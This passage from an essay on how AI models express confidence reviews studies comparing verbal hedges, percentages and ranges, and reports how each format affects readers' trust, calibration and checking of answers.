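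The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When explanations opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure," readers' confidence moved in the expected direction. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, readers were better calibrated and discriminated better, though their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. The models are old, and the readers never saw a number. But the experiment shows that part of the problem is wording that doesn't match the model's confidence, which better hedges could reduce without percentages.

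In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared words with numbers as expressions of confidence. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some users saw a label of high or low confidence, some saw "85%" or "30%," and others saw sources or no indicator.

Readers trusted percentages less than any other format. The difference from labels was statistically significant but small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Readers rated answers marked as high confidence, in words or numbers, only slightly more accurate than those marked low (an average of 3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5), although the high and low percentages were 55 points apart. Once readers learned whether the answer was correct, the format made no significant difference to their trust.

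This is evidence against the objection that numbers give a model false authority, and it agrees with the finding that national security officials were no more willing to act on percentages than on words. But it doesn't show that numbers fail to help, because the researchers displayed high and low confidence with both correct and incorrect answers, so the indicators carried no information about accuracy. A fair test of the proposal would use a model whose numbers were informative and give readers time to learn that.

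A confidence percentage may also create false authority when readers misunderstand what it measures. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took the percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean how much of the answer was accurate, or how much came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Without an explanation, a number can be as ambiguous as a word. A statement such as "60% chance that the state renews the grant by September 30" is much harder to misread than "confidence: 60%."

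Detailed indicators can also reduce checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty shown for single words or word fragments, for the relations stated in an answer, and for the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking relations, which is probably closest to putting a number on each claim, led people to click fewer links and run fewer searches. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A number on every claim could therefore make an argument easier to score but make readers less likely to check it.

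### Numbers, words with numbers, and ranges

A single number is the easiest format to score. Adding a word does not help with scoring, and readers of human analysts' forecasts recovered the intended probability just as well from the number alone. Neither Warren and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues tested a word and a number together in a model's answer. A word may still help someone who reads quickly, but it can conflict with the number, as in "almost certain (70%)." A program can catch such conflicts if the developer has adopted a translation table, and putting the number first makes readers less likely to let the word override it.

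A range is harder to score than a single number, but it can show how much a model's answers vary. Suppose one model, asked the same question five times, answers 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75 percent, while another answers 60 percent every time. Both average 60 percent, but the first model's answer would be more likely to change if someone asked again.

A model's output could include both a 60 percent forecast to be scored and the range of its five attempts, 45 to 75 percent. The range has to appear with an explanation of how it was produced. Otherwise readers may take it as the probabilities that the evidence allows, when it measures only how much the model's answers varied.
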